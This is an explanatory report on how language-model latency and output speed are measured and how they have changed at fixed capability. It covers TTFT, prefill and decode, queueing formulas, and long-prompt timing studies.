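# Trends in the speed and latency of language models at fixed capability

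## How a language model's speed is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users notice how long it takes to start responding after they send a request and how quickly the words then arrive. Both depend on the model, the chips that run it, the software that schedules the work and the number of other customers on the same machines. Two companies can therefore run the same model at very different speeds, and one company can sell it at two speeds for different prices.

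The usual unit is the token, a fragment of text. *LLM Inference Benchmarking*, by the chip maker NVIDIA, puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word. A few years ago, 10 tokens per second counted as fast enough because people read at about that speed. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, calls this standard obsolete because models now reason at length about hard problems and run in loops as software agents.

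### From prompt to answer

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the request travels to a data centre, where a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and the request may have to queue. The model then handles the request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its output. In the second, called decode, it runs once for each further token, taking the previous token as input, until it produces a special token that marks the end. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud, compares this to a program loop with one iteration per token. A 500-token answer needs about 500 iterations, and in ordinary decoding each one must wait for the previous one to finish, even if more chips are available.

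Each new token depends on all the text before it. The model uses that text through intermediate results, called keys and values, that it computed when it first processed each earlier token. Recomputing them for every new token would be very wasteful, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache with the prompt's keys and values, and each decode step reads the cache and adds the entries for one more token. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) notes that arithmetic limits prefill, while the rate at which chips can read their memory limits decode.

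Requests usually share the same chips. The serving software groups several into a batch and processes them together in each pass. According to NVIDIA, as more requests run at once, the whole system produces more tokens per second until it saturates, but each user receives tokens more slowly. When the batch is full, new requests wait.

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending tokens to the user as they become available. Without streaming, the user sees nothing until the whole answer is ready. Streaming makes a service feel quicker, but Microsoft notes that the last token arrives no sooner.

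### The clock and the counter

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs timing tests on commercial AI services several times a day, defines most of the relevant measures in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the response. Reasoning models generate thinking tokens before they answer, and if the service passes these on, TTFT ends at the first thinking token. Time to first answer token is the time from sending the request until the answer begins, and end-to-end time is the time until the final token.

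Output speed is the rate at which one request receives tokens. An older version of Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking Methodology* defined it as the average number of tokens per second after the first token has arrived. On 3 November 2026 the company redefined it as tokens divided by the full duration of the request, including the initial wait, which is closer to what a customer experiences. From here on, "output speed" has the older meaning, which is better for studying what chips and algorithms contribute because it isolates decode.

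Engineers often quote time per output token, the inverse of tokens per second. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), a comparison of two serving programs, calculates it by dividing the time between the first and last tokens by the number of tokens minus one. Fifty milliseconds per token is 20 tokens per second, or about 900 words a minute, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an independent researcher's draft proposal for common definitions.

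Aggregate throughput is the number of tokens per second that a system produces for all its users together. Artificial Analysis' *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes a load test to measure it, in which each query has 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. The testers keep one query running for three minutes, then two at once, then four, and so on up to 64, then add 64 at a time until throughput stops rising. A system's aggregate throughput can be thousands of tokens per second while no single user gets more than a few dozen.

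For a single request, the quantities fit together in one line:

end-to-end time = TTFT + output tokens ÷ output speed

Strictly, the count should exclude the first token, but this matters only for very short answers. The output tokens include any thinking that comes after the first token. The formula works only with the older definition of output speed. With the newer one, dividing the output tokens by the speed already gives the full time, so adding TTFT would count the wait twice.

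### Two imaginary models

Suppose model A starts after half a second and writes 50 tokens per second, while model B starts after 5 seconds and writes 200 tokens per second. B starts 4.5 seconds later but takes 0.005 seconds per token, compared with 0.02 for A, so the gap shrinks by 0.015 seconds with each token. They finish at the same time if the response is 4.5 / 0.015 = 300 tokens long, or about 225 words.

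| Answer length | Model A (0.5 s wait, 50 tokens/s) | Model B (5 s wait, 200 tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.66 s | 5.04 s |
| 100 tokens | 2.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 300 tokens | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 2,000 tokens | 40.5 s | 15 s |

The 8-token row comes from real traffic. In records of coding requests to Azure from 2024, which Agrawal and colleagues tabulate, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median output had 8. Output speed hardly affects the total response time for such requests, but it accounts for nearly all of it when the output is a long report.

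Thinking also adds to the total response time. If B writes 1,000 thinking tokens before a 300-token answer, its TTFT is still 5 seconds, but the answer starts after 10 seconds and ends after 11.5 seconds. A finishes after 6.5 seconds if it answers without thinking. B would still appear four times as fast as A on a leaderboard that ranked models by output speed.

### Two meanings of fixed capability

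Smaller, less capable models are usually faster, so measuring whether models have become faster requires holding something constant. There are two ways to do this, each suited to a different question.

One way to hold capability fixed is to keep the same weights, the numbers a model learned in training. If identical weights run faster this year than last, the speedup comes from chips and serving software. A particularly clear example is the "fast mode" that Anthropic sells for its Claude models, which the company says runs the same model in a faster configuration with no loss of capability. But a comparison at fixed weights leaves out the speed gained when a newer, smaller model can do what once took a large one.

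The same weights can behave differently from one provider to another. Providers often use quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the chips have less data to read. They also write their own low-level code, and sometimes, as Artificial Analysis (2026) puts it, they "simply ship bugs". Default settings and token limits can make a difference too, according to the company's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. A speed record for a well-known model is worth less if the provider achieved it by reducing accuracy. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis began testing how much accuracy each provider's version of an openly released model preserves, using its own deployment of the official weights as the reference.

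The other way is to compare different models that reach the same score on the same test. This captures the full effect of progress, including better training, and is closer to what a buyer cares about. Analysts already track prices this way. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk from Artificial Analysis, describes sorting models into bands by score and tracking the cost of each band over time.

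Models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally capable. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several evaluations, so two models can tie overall while one is much better at code and the other at recalling facts. The tests in the index also change. In February 2025 Artificial Analysis listed seven, including the mathematics sets AIME and MATH-500. A later edition, described in Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 15% of the weight to a knowledge test that also penalises made-up answers. Scores from different editions are therefore not directly comparable. The scores also don't account for how many tokens each model used, so of two models with equal scores, the one with the higher output speed may still take longer per problem.

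### Why published figures disagree

Gaikwad notes in a draft that the field has no standard terminology, and that published work uses even "throughput" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. Testing tools also differ. NVIDIA reports that its own tool, GenAI-Perf, leaves time to first token out of the average gap between tokens, while LLMPerf includes it. LLMPerf also counts the time it spends preparing prompts and storing responses when it computes system throughput. NVIDIA found that such overheads could make up 33% of the benchmark's duration when requests were sent one at a time.

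The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, it warned that the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers' models, estimated the increase at 32–34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42–45% for short ones, with similar growth in the model's output. It based these estimates on ratios in live customer traffic rather than counts of identical texts. If a tokenizer splits text into a third more tokens and the model still writes the same number of tokens per second, the reader gets a quarter fewer words per second. Artificial Analysis used to avoid this problem by recounting every model's output with a single OpenAI tokenizer, but since November 2026 it has used the counts that providers report.

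Load greatly affects measured speed, because a lone request on an idle machine runs faster than customers' requests do at busy hours. Artificial Analysis now runs all its workloads under concurrent load. Its terms also forbid providers to recognise its test traffic and treat it better, for instance by putting it in smaller batches. The company checks for this with separate accounts that look like any developer's, a check that manufacturers' demonstrations lack.

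The size of a speedup also depends on the statistic used to measure it. Anthropic advertises its fast mode as "up to" 2.5 times the usual output tokens per second, and says the gain is not in time to first token (TTFT). Even a customer who gets the full 2.5 times will therefore see a smaller speedup in total response time. A request that takes 5 seconds to start responding and 5 more to generate its output would drop from 10 seconds to 7, which is 1.4 times as fast.

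A median represents typical speed better than a maximum does, but it doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are. Agrawal and colleagues found that early papers on serving systems mostly reported medians, and that later work revealed long delays among the slowest requests. Average time per token can be more misleading. In their example, two requests each wait 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds, but one produces 10 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing total time by tokens gives 1.02 seconds per token for the first and 0.03 for the second, although both users waited the same 10 seconds for output to begin. When they tested vLLM, a widely used serving program, on a task of summarising papers, 60% of requests waited more than 25 seconds, yet this was barely visible in the plot of time per token. A steady stream of tokens can also have the same average as one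 that arrives in bursts with long stalls between them.

Prompt length can outweigh all of these effects on time to first token (TTFT). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a TTFT of 1.32 seconds with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds with one of about 850,000. A reported TTFT therefore means little unless the prompt length is also given.

A subtler error can arise because some services withhold the thinking tokens, so the customer receives only the answer. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore separates the time to the first generated token from the time to the first visible token. Output speed is harder to correct. If model B from the example hid its 1,000 thinking tokens, a tester could divide all 1,300 tokens by the 1.5 seconds of visible output and report 867 tokens per second for a model that generates 200. Artificial Analysis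 long estimated the time to the first answer token from a model's average thinking length on 60 prompts, and assumed 2,000 tokens where it had no average. It now times each request directly.

Measured speed also depends on where testers take the measurement. Timing at the model engine leaves out delays from the network, login checks and safety filters, which customers also experience. Gaikwad's draft would require testers to state where they measure. Artificial Analysis measures from the customer's side, but only from one Google Cloud region in the central United States, and it concedes that this may favour providers with servers nearby.

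Its own series also has breaks. In March 2026 its site switched the default speed from 1,000-token prompts to 10,000-token prompts. In November it made the headline figure an average over several workloads, including long agent sessions, and changed how it defined output speed and counted tokens. Under the new definition, model B's speed would fall from 200 tokens per second to 133 on a 2,000-token answer and to 46 on a 300-token one, even with the same model and chips.

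## How much faster models of equal capability have become

Language models of equal ability have become several times faster since 2023. That year GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, generated about 40 tokens per second. Two years later, customers could get more than 300 tokens per second from models of comparable ability. The most capable models have sped up only a little, to roughly 50 to 80 tokens per second at their default settings in late 2026.

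This pattern is based on few figures, some of them rough. The growth rate also depends heavily on the model, provider and test score chosen.

### The published record

Price trends are better documented than speed trends. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

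The closest equivalent for speed is in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a page whose charts include output speed and time per task at successive capability thresholds. The company sets these thresholds with its Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models on one ability scale based on their results on many tests. Its better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable because its tests change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and 57 in the November version, which used a different set of tests.

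Artificial Analysis's speed charts don't give an annual growth rate, and they leave out some of the fastest services. The company usually takes a model's speed from the model creator's own service, and uses the median across providers if it has no such figure. If one provider runs an open model several times faster than the others, the chart hardly changes. The charts also use the company's newer definition of output speed, so readers can't simply use them to extend older figures.

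Independent testers measure speed in their own ways. *How fast are LLMs in production?* (2024) describes how the company Straive timed its staff's requests to various models. Straive divided output tokens by total time, including the time to connect, and counted only successful requests. Its figures therefore reflect a provider's slow days, but they don't belong in the same series as speeds measured after the first token.

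Artificial Analysis's pages on individual models show only the last few days of measurements. Anyone who wants a history has to assemble it from dated copies, talks and company announcements. The growth rates below are calculations from such figures, and no source publishes them as statistics. They use the formula

annual growth = (later speed ÷ earlier speed)^(1 ÷ years)

### GPT-4's level of ability

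The best pair of dated figures comes from *Trends Across the AI Frontier* (Hill-Smith and Cameron, 2025), a conference talk by the founders of Artificial Analysis. Cameron recalled that GPT-4 produced about 40 tokens per second in 2023, and reported that models of comparable intelligence exceeded 300 by the time of the talk, a gain of at least 7.5 times. If the first figure is from mid-2023, the two are about two years apart and speed grew about 2.7 times per year.

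The result is approximate because the starting speed was recalled from memory and the later speed is a lower bound for a model that Cameron did not name. It also depends on the start date. The rate falls to 2.4 times per year if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, and rises to 3.8 if counted from the end of 2023. There is little doubt that speed increased, though, since the talk grouped models by intelligence and output speed rose in every group.

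The choice of provider can change the result even more. In late 2025 the code editor company Windsurf released SWE-1.5, a coding model that ran at up to 950 tokens per second on Cerebras chips (Willison, 2026). If SWE-1.5 is at least as capable as GPT-4, which seems fair for programming but is less clear for other work, speed at that level grew about fourfold per year between mid-2023 and late 2025. This estimate is generous because it compares a typical speed in 2023 with a maker's advertised maximum on specialised hardware.

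The capability threshold had surprisingly little effect on the growth rate in mid-2025, even though weaker models are usually faster. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) shows that models scoring at least 50 on the Intelligence Index of the time became the fastest class for the first time that quarter, so customers no longer gained speed by choosing a weaker model than the fastest one in the comparison. The report's chart marks Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that can reason before answering, among the new releases.

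Speed still improved far more slowly than price. Hill-Smith and Cameron reported that the cost of GPT-4-level intelligence fell more than 100-fold between mid-2023 and their talk, or at least 10-fold per year. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) reports that the price per token for models at the level of o1, OpenAI's first major reasoning model, fell 128-fold during 2025.

Shrinking a model lowers its cost more than it raises its speed. Epoch AI found that the speed of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of its parameter count. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, but by this rule it runs only about three times as fast. Processing requests in larger batches also lowers the cost per token without making individual responses faster.

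Growth in total output is also a poor measure of the speed of one stream. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models more than triples each year, as companies install more chips and chips become more efficient. At the end of 2025, that capacity could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length.

### The same weights on newer machines

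Much of the speed gain at GPT-4's level came from replacing GPT-4 with smaller models. Isolating the contribution of chips and serving software would require tracking the same weights for several years, and the public data for this is poor. Artificial Analysis measured Llama 3 70B, an openly released Meta model with 70 billion parameters, at about 150 tokens per second in 2024 on GPUs, the type of chip that serves most language models. Showing a trend would take later measurements under similar conditions, but customers tend to move to newer models, and Artificial Analysis tests a model less often once it has been superseded.

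Providers can serve the same model on the same date at speeds different enough to obscure a trend over time. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) compares companies serving Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Three makers of specialised chips, Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, often delivered higher output speeds than providers using NVIDIA hardware, although some charged more or accepted only shorter prompts. A series that began with an NVIDIA-based provider and ended with Cerebras would show a large increase in speed that a customer could have obtained on a single day by switching providers.

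In Epoch AI's model of GPU inference, speed rises with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the same language model about 26% faster. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens for the large one to check at once, can double the speed again, for a combined gain of about 2.5 times. Because speculative decoding is largely a one-time improvement, a model with fixed weights running on GPUs probably speeds up much more slowly than the 2.7 times per year at GPT-4's level of capability.

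Cameron also mentioned more than 1,000 tokens per second on NVIDIA's B200 chips but didn't name the model or the workload. That figure could be for a small model, so it can't be used to extend the trend from Llama 3 70B's 150 tokens per second.

### The newest models at their default speed

The table below gives default speeds for leading models since 2023. It omits some record holders and includes other models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which led neither the overall nor the open-weight ranking. That model is included because it is a very large open model whose size is public.

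| Date | Model | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 40 | Recollection in a 2025 talk |
| Early 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 94 | One question, initial wait included |
| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 73 | Implied by a competitor's claim |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | Figure reported at launch |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | Figure reported at release |
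| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | Artificial Analysis, older definition |
| 1 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | Artificial Analysis, older definition |

The last two rows are the most reliable. The Claude Fable 5.1 figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, where speeds range from 55 to 69 depending on how much effort the user asks the model to spend. The Opus 5 figure comes from a news article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is only indirect. Windsurf advertised SWE-1.5 as 13 times as fast, and dividing SWE-1.5's maximum speed of 950 by 13 gives 73. Since 950 was a maximum, the true figure for Sonnet 4.5 may have been lower.

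From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, default speed rose by about a third in a little over three years, or 9% per year. If Fable 5.1 is the endpoint instead, the rate is 14% per year. A small error in the starting figure would change these rates noticeably, but no plausible correction would bring them near the rates at which models of GPT-4's ability have become faster.

| What the calculation follows | Tokens per second | Years | Growth per year |
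|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's level, mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 40 → 300 | 2.0 | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4's level, dated from its release | 40 → 300 | 2.25 | 2.4 times |
| GPT-4's level, ending with SWE-1.5 on Cerebras | 40 → 950 | 2.3 | about 4 times |
| Frontier default, ending with GPT-6 Astra | 40 → 53.7 | 3.3 | 1.09 times |
| Frontier default, ending with Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 → 62.2 | 3.3 | 1.14 times |

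Some prominent models were faster in between. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that answers without a thinking stage, took a median of 4.7 seconds to produce a 500-token response in Hill-Smith and Cameron's data, or 106 tokens per second including the initial wait. It wasn't the most intelligent model on sale, because reasoning models already led the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top, and it wrote 1,967 tokens in about 21 seconds when Artificial Analysis gave it a logic puzzle. Measured from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, speed fell by more than 40%. In these figures, frontier speed varies by company and release and doesn't climb steadily.

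OpenAI's advertising also implies standard speeds in the tens of tokens per second. It has offered GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, at up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. For GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding product, it advertises up to 300 tokens per second and up to 8 times standard speed, which implies about 38. These estimates are unreliable because they divide one "up to" figure by another, and the Astra estimate is well below the speed Artificial Analysis measured for that model through OpenAI's ordinary service.

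### The models of November 2026

By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, which would raise the measured 62 tokens per second to at most about 81. It also claims that Claude Opus 5.5 is over 30% faster than Opus 5, or roughly 69 tokens per second. If both claims hold, Anthropic's newest models are somewhat faster than their predecessors but still generate fewer than 100 tokens per second. Two releases are too few to show that the flat period is over.

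Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 50 to 54 tokens per second in October, depending on the effort setting, and at 45 to 49 for the same settings on 23 November. The apparent slowdown may reflect a change in measurement, because Artificial Analysis overhauled its method on 3 November and began counting failed requests as a speed of zero.

Including the initial wait in output speed explains at most part of the drop, because it should lower the figure most for short responses. Astra writes the fewest tokens at low effort, but its figure fell only from 50 to 49 there, compared with 54 to 45 at maximum effort. Requests that exceeded the test's time limit and scored zero might account for some of the drop. OpenAI may also have changed how it serves the model, particularly since it has released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. With so many changes at once, no single correction factor can make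 the October and November figures comparable.

### Larger models as an explanation

Frontier models gained little speed from the improvements in chips and software between 2023 and 2026, probably because the models also grew larger. Artificial Analysis estimates that larger models have raised the computation per query about fivefold, while better training has let small models do the same work with about a tenth of the computation. It calls these figures "highly indicative", meaning that they show the direction and rough size of each change.

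Epoch AI's rule can be used to check whether such numbers could produce the two trends. Suppose that memory bandwidth doubled and speculative decoding doubled speed, for the combined gain of 2.5 times. At fixed capability, a tenfold reduction in size adds a factor of √10, or 3.2, for a total gain of 8, compared with at least 7.5 in Hill-Smith and Cameron's figures. At the frontier, a fivefold increase in size divides speed by √5, or 2.2, leaving a gain of about 13%. Starting from 40 tokens per second, that predicts 45, compared with 54 for GPT-6 Astra and 62 for Fable 5.1.

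The inputs are too rough to justify such a close match, because the calculation treats computation as if it were parameter count and uses the same hardware gain for periods of different length. Still, it shows that larger models could plausibly have offset most of three years of improvement in chips and software.

The explanation is more complicated for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis found that earlier ones typically used about 25% of their parameters per token, while those from 2025 used less than 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. On similar machines, Epoch AI's rule would make it faster than Llama 3 70B, at about 180 tokens per second, if only the active parameters mattered, but would put it at about 31 if all of them did. Its reported speed is 78 tokens per second. The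 comparison is rough because the rule describes dense models and the two services used different chips and software, but it suggests that active parameters alone are a poor guide to speed.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size, so nobody outside the company can check whether size is what keeps it in the tens.

There is also good evidence that default speeds are partly a business decision. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same Opus 5 weights at about 130 tokens per second, so the model's size doesn't limit it to the default speed of 53. Slower service lets more customers share the same chips, which lowers the cost of each token. Larger models are more expensive to run fast, and companies have apparently kept the default near a pace most customers accept.

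### Waiting times

No comparable growth rate exists for time to first token (TTFT). Small models already responded almost immediately in 2025, when Artificial Analysis' *Command-R (08-2024)* gave 0.28 seconds for a model Cohere had released the year before. In November 2026, the shortest times were 0.18 seconds for Tiny Aya Global and 0.40 seconds for Phi-4 Multimodal, both small models. These times include the trip across the network, which leaves little room for improvement. The test conditions also changed between the two dates, so it is unclear whether the small difference reflects progress.

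For frontier models, the wait for an answer depends mostly on how long the model reasons first. In late November, GPT-6 Astra took 3 seconds to begin its answer at its lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at its highest, with nearly the same output speed at both. The high and extra-high settings both scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, but the first answer token took 37 seconds at high and 97 seconds at extra-high. A TTFT trend for GPT-6 Astra would therefore mean very little without the effort setting.

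The figures also fluctuate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave 214 seconds for the highest setting on 5 November, 7% more than on 23 November. The median for models in the same price range fell from 16 seconds to 13 over the same period. Some of that fall could have come from new models joining the group rather than existing models becoming faster.

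Thinking has often cancelled the benefit of faster output. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 21 seconds on a puzzle that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not think first, answered in about 4. Gemini wrote roughly twice as many tokens per second, but more than ten times as many tokens in total. GPT-4o's answer was wrong, so this isn't a comparison at equal capability. Across the Intelligence Index in mid-2025, reasoning models used an average of 78 million output tokens and other models about 10 million. That nearly eightfold difference is enough to cancel the entire speed gain at GPT-4's level since 2023.

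The time to finish a task can also fall while output speed stays the same. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scores higher, at 72.6% compared with 65.7%. OpenAI simulated the delays, so these times are less certain than independent timings. If Sol's standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, the two models generate tokens at nearly the same rate, and Astra finishes sooner because it needs fewer tokens or fewer steps.

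## The wait before the first token

Time to first token (TTFT) includes the trip across the network, the conversion of text into tokens, any time in a queue, and prefill. Prefill produces the first token, so the first decode pass comes just after TTFT ends. But if a service hides its model's thinking, many decode passes come before the first token the customer sees.

The network trip is short, since small models can respond in under 0.2 seconds including the trip. Tokenization is usually minor too. In *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving*, Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) found that tokenization took 2% of the median TTFT for a 130,000-token prompt to a small Llama model. Most of the variation in TTFT comes from the queue and prefill.

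### The queue

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, use a standard result from queueing theory to estimate the average wait at a machine that prefills one prompt at a time:

average TTFT = D + R × D² ÷ (2 × (1 − R × D))

Here D is the prefill time in seconds and R is the number of requests arriving per second. The second term is the time in the queue. If prefill takes half a second and one request arrives per second, the machine is busy half the time and the average queueing time is 0.25 seconds. Near full load, a 6% increase in traffic, from 1.8 to 1.9 requests per second, more than doubles the average queueing time, from 2.25 to 4.75 seconds.

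The formula assumes that all prompts have the same length and that requests arrive independently at random. Real traffic is harder to serve. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to a commercial platform and found that requests for most models came in bursts. When a machine became overloaded, the slowest tenth of TTFTs rose sharply, especially for long prompts, while decode times hardly changed. Prompt lengths also vary, so a short question can have to wait behind a very long document.

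A customer therefore can't infer TTFT from a machine's prefill speed. In *Mind the Delay* (2026), estimates based on prefill throughput alone were off by 85% on average, compared with 5% for a method that simulated the waiting requests and their batches.

### Estimating prefill time

Prefill and decode read the same weights from memory, but prefill uses each weight for all the prompt's tokens at once, while decode uses it for only one new token per request. So arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, while data movement usually limits decode. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral-7B's main matrix multiplications took nearly as long for one decode token as for 128 prompt tokens.

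Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives a first estimate:

prefill time ≈ prompt tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ usable operations per second

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each prompt token needs 98 billion operations. Suppose it runs with 4-bit weights on eight of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's hardware figures imply a peak of 10 quadrillion operations per second for each chip, and its comparison with real benchmarks suggests that about 65% of the peak is usable, or 52 quadrillion operations per second across the eight chips. A 1,000-token prompt would then take 1.9 milliseconds and a million-token prompt 1.9 seconds.

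Both figures are too low. For the short prompt, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. All 1.6 trillion parameters occupy 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the eight chips need at least 12.5 milliseconds to read them. A lone prompt would have to reach about 6,600 tokens before the arithmetic took longer. Dense models reach that point at much shorter lengths because every token uses every parameter. Zhong and colleagues found that with a 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens were enough to fully occupy an older A100 chip.

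For the long prompt, the estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. In full attention, every token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the prompt quadruples the total work. Epoch AI counts the operations per token as

2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × attention heads × layers

Each layer of a model runs several attention heads side by side, and each head compares the current token with earlier ones. A dense model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. Its weights require 140 billion operations per token, and attention adds 2.6 million for each earlier token. Averaged over a 1,000-token prompt, attention adds about 1% to the number of operations. At 100,000 tokens it nearly doubles the total, and at a million it requires more than nine times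 as many operations as the weights.

### Epoch AI's measurements of long prompts

OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. This difference led Epoch AI to test in 2026 whether the two companies' models slow down differently as prompts grow. It timed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol on prompts from about 50,000 to 850,000 tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on prompts from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens.

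The prompts were text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, followed by an instruction to answer "OK". Epoch AI turned reasoning off and sent one request at a time, with the lengths in random order so that a busy period wouldn't affect only the long prompts. Each prompt contained a new 16-digit number after about 2,050 tokens, so the server couldn't reuse earlier work on the text that followed. Epoch AI sent 5 to 14 requests at each length, depending on the model.

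Epoch AI then fitted the curve TTFT = α + βx + γx², where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The constant α covers delays that don't depend on prompt length, and γ measures how strongly the curve bends upward. The waits below are calculated from these curves, using the straight-line fits for Claude. Epoch AI published the added times in the last two columns.

| Model | TTFT at 100,000 tokens | TTFT at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more tokens, at 1 million |
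|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

The waits for Terra and Sol clearly grow faster than prompt length. At 850,000 tokens, the quadratic term accounts for about half of Terra's wait. Sonnet 5's curve is almost straight. The result for Opus 5 is much less certain, because its times varied so much that the 95% interval for γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7. That range includes Terra's estimate of 8.0, so Opus 5's curve could bend as much as Terra's.

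The Claude models have straighter curves but are still slower at the lengths people can use today. On these fits, Terra would become slower than Sonnet 5 only at about 900,000 tokens, and Sol slower than Opus 5 only beyond Sol's limit of 1.05 million. Epoch AI extended the curves to 10 million tokens, where another 10,000 would add 2.2 seconds to the wait for Sol and 0.13 seconds for Sonnet 5. It calls this a stress test because nobody has measured these models at such lengths.

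Epoch AI infers that Anthropic relies much less on full attention than OpenAI does. That is plausible, particularly for Sonnet 5, because several developers of open models have made the same change. But timings from outside can't prove it, because a provider could also flatten the curve by assigning more chips to longer prompts. The timings don't reveal a model's size either. If we ignore attention and all other delays, Sonnet 5's slope would fit a model with about 340 billion active parameters on the eight chips from the earlier example, or one with 42 billion on a single chip.

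The curve varies among newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's bends about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol's quadratic term is 59% smaller than GPT-6 Sol's, and it starts responding 13% sooner at 850,000 tokens but a second later at 50,000. Epoch AI doesn't identify the cause.

### Prefix caching

Epoch AI's prompts were almost entirely new to the server, but software agents mostly resend old text. At each step, a coding agent resends the whole conversation with a small addition, such as the output of a program it has just run. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 developers' use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median step contained about 119,000 tokens that the server had already processed and 875 new ones.

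Prefix caching takes advantage of this repetition by keeping the KV cache after a request ends. If a later request begins with the same tokens, the server runs prefill only on the rest. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, found that caching cut GPT-4o's TTFT from 4.3 to 1.7 seconds for a 50,000-token prompt. The gains were smaller in research sessions with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, where the best caching strategy for each of four models shortened TTFT by 6% to 31%.

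Some of the wait remains even when nearly the whole prompt is cached. Zhu and colleagues estimated from Codex's logs that a typical step still took 3.1 seconds to produce its first token, far longer than prefilling 875 tokens should take. Tokenization may account for a little of this, because the server must convert the whole prompt into tokens before it can look for a match. In Siavashi and colleagues' test, a cache hit raised tokenization's share of TTFT from 2% to 67%. Tokenizing on a GPU then made TTFT 2.1 to 2.4 times shorter than with the standard tokenizer, although faster CPU tokenizers did almost as well for single requests.

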